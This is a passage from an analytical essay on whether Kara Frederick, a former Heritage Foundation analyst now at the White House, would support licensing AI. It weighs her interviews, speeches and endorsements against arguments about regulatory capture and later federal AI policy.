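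Her opt-in rule could help incumbents in another way. Google and Meta collect enormous amounts of data from their own users, while smaller advertisers often depend on data that others collect. A rule against sharing would hurt the smaller companies more unless Congress also limited what the largest could do with their own data. Frederick partly addressed this by asking for strict limits on microtargeting, which uses personal data to aim advertisements at narrow groups. Maureen Ohlhausen, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission who testified beside her, thought a single national standard would help small businesses by lowering their compliance costs.

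These positions show that Frederick was willing to regulate large technology companies, including the algorithms they use to rank posts and search results, which are often AI systems. Her proposals would have punished harmful conduct, required disclosure or restricted the use of data, but none would have required a license. They are consistent with either opposing an AI license or supporting one for Hawley's reasons.

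## What she said about AI regulation in talks and interviews

Frederick's position is also unclear from her talks and interviews. In the reports that quote her, she says nothing about licensing AI, creating a federal AI agency or letting the leading AI companies write the rules. She came closest when she said at a panel in December 2024, a month before she joined the White House, that AI needed guardrails, but she also wanted fewer regulatory constraints.

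### Fox interviews in 2023 and early 2024

Most of the evidence from her television interviews consists of headlines. George Mason University's list of her appearances includes an April 2023 Fox Business segment on whether AI was a global threat or the technology of the future, which aired a month before Altman proposed a license. Fox News interviewed her for a March 2024 report on AI's dangers, and a month later it quoted her in a headline as saying that China was taking AI "very seriously." She was evidently discussing AI on television throughout the licensing debate, but the headlines don't show whether anyone asked her about licenses.

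In a headline from January 27, 2024, Fox News credited her with the view that AI companies and Congress both had a responsibility to tighten the rules on deepfakes. Explicit AI-generated images of Taylor Swift had spread across X a few days earlier. In March, Fox Business interviewed her for a report on AI-generated fake nudes for sale on Etsy. The report described deepfake laws as lagging behind.

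So she wanted Congress to act on at least one harm from AI, but Congress could do that without licensing anyone. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became law in 2025, prohibits distributing nonconsensual AI-generated sexual images, as National Review notes. It punishes the person who shares the image and leaves developers free to build image generators. A licensing requirement would apply earlier, by controlling who could release a generator, but would do little about generators people can already run at home.

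In February 2024, Frederick criticized Google in a Fox Business interview headlined "Google's 'woke' culture is driving its AI code." Google had just stopped its Gemini chatbot from generating images of people because it had produced historically absurd ones, such as Black soldiers in Nazi uniforms. Google explained that it had tuned Gemini to show a range of people and had overlooked requests where that made no sense. This explanation supports part of her complaint, because the errors came from a deliberate choice about how to represent people. It doesn't prove that politics drove the choice, since a company with customers worldwide also has a commercial reason to show a range of people.

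Conservatives could see Gemini as a reason to support licensing, because a license could require political neutrality, or as a reason to oppose it, because licensing could let officials impose their own politics on every model at once.

### American values and Chinese AI

On July 9, 2024, Frederick told the National Conservatism Conference in Washington that conservatives had to offer an "affirmative vision for AI," according to Pero (2024) in *Some ‘Affirmative’ Conservative Solutions to Big Tech Dangers*. This vision would include American values, transparency and self-government. She thought American technology built this way would be a "bulwark" against Chinese language models that incorporate "core socialist values." She also said that people are the "image bearers of God" and can and should bend machines to their will.

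The phrase "core socialist values" comes from the Chinese government, whose 2023 rules require generative AI services to uphold those values. Companies must also put many public chatbots through a security assessment and register them with the authorities, which in practice works much like a license. Frederick could have cited this as strong support for Americans for Prosperity's warning that officials could use licenses to control AI companies, but Pero does not report her making that argument.

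She discussed China again that year on *Zero Hour*, James Poulos's interview show. Blaze Media's *Can we win the tech cold war with China?* quotes her as saying that products designed with American values would be "our strategic advantage." She argued that if the United States and its allies solved the problem of privacy, they could "dictate the design" of products the rest of the world wanted. But she said the country had "ceded a lot of that power to China."

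TikTok fits this argument poorly. Frederick had repeatedly warned about the app's access to personal data, yet more than 100 million Americans used it. Privacy may matter more to governments and businesses, which often check a product's security before buying it, than to people choosing an app for entertainment.

Zero Hour's description of its episode *What Biden Is Doing WRONG with AI* accuses the administration of increasing its control over online activity and describes Big Tech companies as "consolidating power." Those two complaints could begin an argument about regulatory capture, but they are the show's words. The remarks by Frederick that Blaze Media quotes criticize the United States for doing too little to shape technology and don't mention Biden.

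George Mason's list also includes a September 6, 2024 Politico interview titled "5 questions for the Heritage Foundation's Kara Frederick." It isn't clear from the title whether any of the questions were about AI.

### The digital bill of rights

At the July conference, Frederick also proposed a digital bill of rights that would protect the ability of families and individuals "to process and compute as they see fit." Such a right would limit what the government can do to people who own or use computers. Pero does not report which government actions Frederick would have prohibited, what exceptions she would have allowed, or whether she wanted an ordinary law or a constitutional amendment.

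Others have since written such a right into legislation. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative group that drafts model bills for state legislatures, wrote the *Right to Compute Act*, which would require any government restriction on the lawful use of computing resources, including machine learning, to be "narrowly tailored" and "demonstrably necessary" to fulfill a compelling government interest. Montana passed a law with a similar test in April 2025, according to the James Madison Institute's *Safeguarding Computational Liberty in America*.

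A court applying ALEC's test to an AI license would first ask what the license was for. Preventing a model from helping someone build a biological weapon would almost certainly count as a compelling interest, while protecting established companies from competition would not. The court would then ask whether the license restricted more people than necessary. A license for every chatbot would probably fail, but one limited to models shown to be capable of helping build such weapons would have a better chance. The government would also have to show that a less restrictive measure, such as a mandatory safety test, would not be enough.

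A right to compute would make a broad licensing requirement very hard to defend but would not rule out a narrow one. It could also expose a rule that mainly protected incumbents. But judges would need expert advice on which models were dangerous, so the leading companies could influence them much as they might a regulator.

Much would also depend on whom the right protected. Montana's law covers organizations as well as individuals, while Frederick spoke of families and individuals. Her wording clearly covers someone running an open-weight model at home, but it may not cover a company spending hundreds of millions of dollars to train a new one. Requiring that company to get a license could still affect the home user, who couldn't download the new model if the regulator blocked its release.

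State laws of this kind offer little protection against the federal government. A bill in Ohio would limit the power of state agencies and local governments to require permits for computing, but a later legislature could repeal it, and it could not block a federal license because federal law overrides conflicting state law. A federal statute could stop agencies from creating a license on their own, but only a constitutional amendment would stop Congress from creating one. Politicians often use the phrase "bill of rights" for ordinary legislation, though it may suggest an amendment.

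### Guardrails and fewer constraints

Frederick's fullest reported remarks on AI regulation come from a December 9, 2024, conference at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. CSIS's program, *International AI Policy* (2024), lists her on a panel about the incoming Trump administration with Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute and Brandon Pugh of the R Street Institute. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reported that she described the conservative vision as "to the moon, to Mars-esque" and including "less regulatory constraints."

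She also praised the Republican platform on AI as "an affirmative agenda." That platform promised to repeal Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which required developers of the most powerful models to report their training plans and safety test results to the government, but not to get permission before releasing a model. The panelists expected Trump to revoke the order, and he did so on his first day in office. MeriTalk does not quote Frederick on the order, but her praise for the platform suggests she did not want to keep it unchanged.

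The panel also discussed whether the new administration would keep the federal AI Safety Institute, which tested models with their developers' voluntary cooperation. "Guardrails matter," Frederick said. She did not think the "Wild West" had worked elsewhere in technology and doubted it would work for AI. But she warned that the term "AI safety" had become "radioactive in some very conservative circles."

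It is hard to tell what Frederick meant by "guardrails." Pugh used the word for standards and best practices that the government encourages without enforcing. Hawley had used it a year earlier for conditions a company would have to meet to get a license. Pugh's meaning fits the discussion better, because the institute had no power to block a model. But MeriTalk quoted only a few sentences from a session scheduled for an hour, so Frederick may have been more specific elsewhere in it.

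Her comparison of AI with the rest of the technology industry is a reasonable argument for acting early. By the time Congress seriously considered stronger protections for children online, social media companies had hundreds of millions of users and well-funded lobbyists. But an early rule is also more likely to regulate the wrong thing, because nobody yet knows which uses of AI will cause the most trouble. Frederick could want both guardrails and fewer constraints without contradicting herself if she meant to replace some rules with others, but she doesn't specify in the quoted remarks which rules she would add or remove.

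While at the Heritage Foundation, Frederick endorsed the Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act, which gives a better idea of what regulation she would accept. Senator John Thune, a South Dakota Republican, introduced the bill in November 2023 with Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and others. In a Heritage statement, Frederick said that it "rightfully prioritizes transparency for AI in high-risk settings" and left room for innovation. The foundation called the bill "narrowly targeted" and said that it avoided "innovation-killing overregulation."

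The bill would have required reports from organizations that use AI in important decisions, such as those about housing, employment and credit. For the most critical uses, such as running essential infrastructure, companies would have had to assess the risks and certify that they met Commerce Department standards, without waiting for an agency to approve the system. This is binding federal regulation but not licensing, so Frederick was not against all new rules for AI.

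A small company that self-certifies would not have to wait for a permit, but it would still have to pay for the assessment. Regulatory capture would still be possible under the bill, because an advisory committee that included industry would help the Commerce Department develop the standards. Frederick does not address that possibility in her published praise for the bill.

That December, Frederick also discussed Big Tech and AI under Trump on Fox's *Sunday Night in America*. Fox News' *Kara Frederick tells Big Tech titans the 'enforcers are coming to town'* gives her message in its title. Enforcers usually punish companies for breaking existing laws, which would fit her support for antitrust cases. But an agency can also enforce the terms of a license, so the phrase is weak evidence about whether she wanted licensing.

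### Capture through weak rules

Frederick distrusted the largest technology companies and wanted lighter regulation of AI. In her quoted remarks on AI, she did not connect these views by arguing, as an opponent of licensing would, that those companies would use regulation to keep out competitors. She had made a similar argument in 2022, when she accused Big Tech of using national security to defeat antitrust bills.

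Even if she had, lighter regulation would not necessarily prevent capture. Suppose a license would cost a company $5 million a year but protect only $2 million of its profits from new competitors. The company would be $3 million better off without the license and might lobby against it, even if the public needed the protection. If it persuaded Congress to leave a dangerous product unregulated, it would have captured policy as much as a company that wrote a license to suit itself.

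Experts on AI policy seem to worry about this more than about excessive regulation. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Kevin Wei and colleagues (2024) reviewed social scientists' theories of regulatory capture and then interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy. They asked what a captured policy would look like, which companies were trying to influence policy and how. The experts mainly worried that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or regulation that overemphasized some goals at the expense of others.

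In 15 of the 17 interviews, participants identified agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems policymakers pay attention to, as a channel of influence. They identified advocacy, such as lobbying, in 13 interviews, influence over academic research in 10, and companies' control over the information policymakers receive in nine. Wei and colleagues recommended building more technical expertise inside government, finding independent funding for research and giving civil society groups better access to policymakers.

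Seventeen interviews can show how informed people think capture happens, but not how often it happens or how much it changes a law. The experts' judgments also depend on what they think good policy would be. Someone who considers AI dangerous will tend to see a weak law as evidence of capture, while someone who thinks the danger is exaggerated may see it as sensible restraint.

Still, the companies are using some of these channels. In April 2026, Semafor's *Debatable* reported that Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI were spending money on politics to influence AI rules, and that Altman had published his own blueprint for regulation. Voters have to look at what a company is asking for, not just its spending, to tell whether it wants a strict rule that hurts its rivals or a weak one that leaves it alone.

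### Federal policy since she joined the White House

Frederick appears to have made no public statement on AI since joining the White House in January 2025. Her silence is poor evidence of her views. A former White House AI adviser told Lawfare that staff there can't simply "throw out ideas" and have to stay within what the West Wing has agreed, which the adviser considered normal for any administration.

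Her job doesn't show that she wrote the administration's AI policy, since a senior policy advisor can work on many subjects. In June 2026, the Jerusalem Post reported that a different official, Sriram Krishnan, was leaving and that he had been involved in the effort to create a national AI framework.

The administration issued an AI action plan in July 2025 that emphasized innovation and infrastructure. In December, it issued an executive order calling for a "minimally burdensome" national approach, according to the National Governors Association's *In Summary*. In the order, the administration warned that differing state laws could raise companies' costs and slow innovation, and directed officials to prepare recommendations for Congress.

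The White House released those nonbinding recommendations on March 20, 2026. Crossan, Franco and Serafino (2026), in *White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, list child safety, free speech, innovation and the preemption of some state laws among the framework's priorities. The White House also warns Congress in the framework against vague standards and open-ended liability. Cooper, Weaver and colleagues (2026), in *Takeaways from the White House’s Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, found that the framework is short on details and that some of its ideas compete with one another.

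Child safety and free speech were also Frederick's priorities at Heritage, but so many other Republicans share them that the overlap is weak evidence of who influenced the framework. Preempting state laws fits less well with her 2022 preference for leaving technology decisions to the states.

The framework urges Congress not to create a new AI regulator. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *What the Headlines Get Wrong About Trump's AI Plan* objects that this would leave the most capable models to industry-led standards, which a few chief executives could abandon whenever they liked. This is the kind of capture that worried the experts Wei interviewed. The objection is strongest for disasters that would mostly harm people other than a company's customers, because the company could lose sales by taking time for precautions but would bear only part of the damage if it skipped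 them.

A voluntary framework for frontier models followed in August 2026, and critics call it de facto licensing. A voluntary program can work like a license if a company expects officials to punish it for refusing to join, perhaps by denying it government contracts. Frederick had objected to similar pressure on social media platforms, but nobody has quoted her raising that objection to the August framework. She may have supported it, opposed it or had nothing to do with it.

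Republican attitudes toward AI safety have changed since Frederick called the term radioactive. Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* describes how Steve Bannon and Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene joined Democrats in 2025 in opposing a ten-year ban on most state AI laws. In 2026, Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reported that a growing number of administration officials shared concerns that the White House had once dismissed. A speaker at a later National Conservatism Conference attacked the argument that the country must accept AI to beat China, which had been central to Frederick's earlier talk at the event.

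Heritage's later publications are no better a guide to her views, partly because they take different positions. *Federal AI Power Grab Could End State Protections for Kids and Workers* (Cochrane, 2025) opposed the ban because it would stop states from enforcing "commonsense safeguards." Daniel Cochrane had written with Frederick about the FBI eight months earlier. A year after his article, Bret Swanson, who directs Heritage's Center for Technology and the Human Person, complained that state legislators were introducing thousands of "anti-AI bills."

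In *Sam Altman & Jensen Huang Visit Washington, D.C. at Our AI Moment*, Swanson (2026) also made the argument about capture that is missing from Frederick's remarks. He called a centralized partnership between government and "Big AI," formed "under the guise of safety," the "ultimate threat." He thought competition between many open and closed models was often the best regulation. With competition, a company whose chatbot is biased or careless with data can lose customers. But competition does much less to stop a company from selling a model that helps customers attack someone else, since those customers may be satisfied with it.
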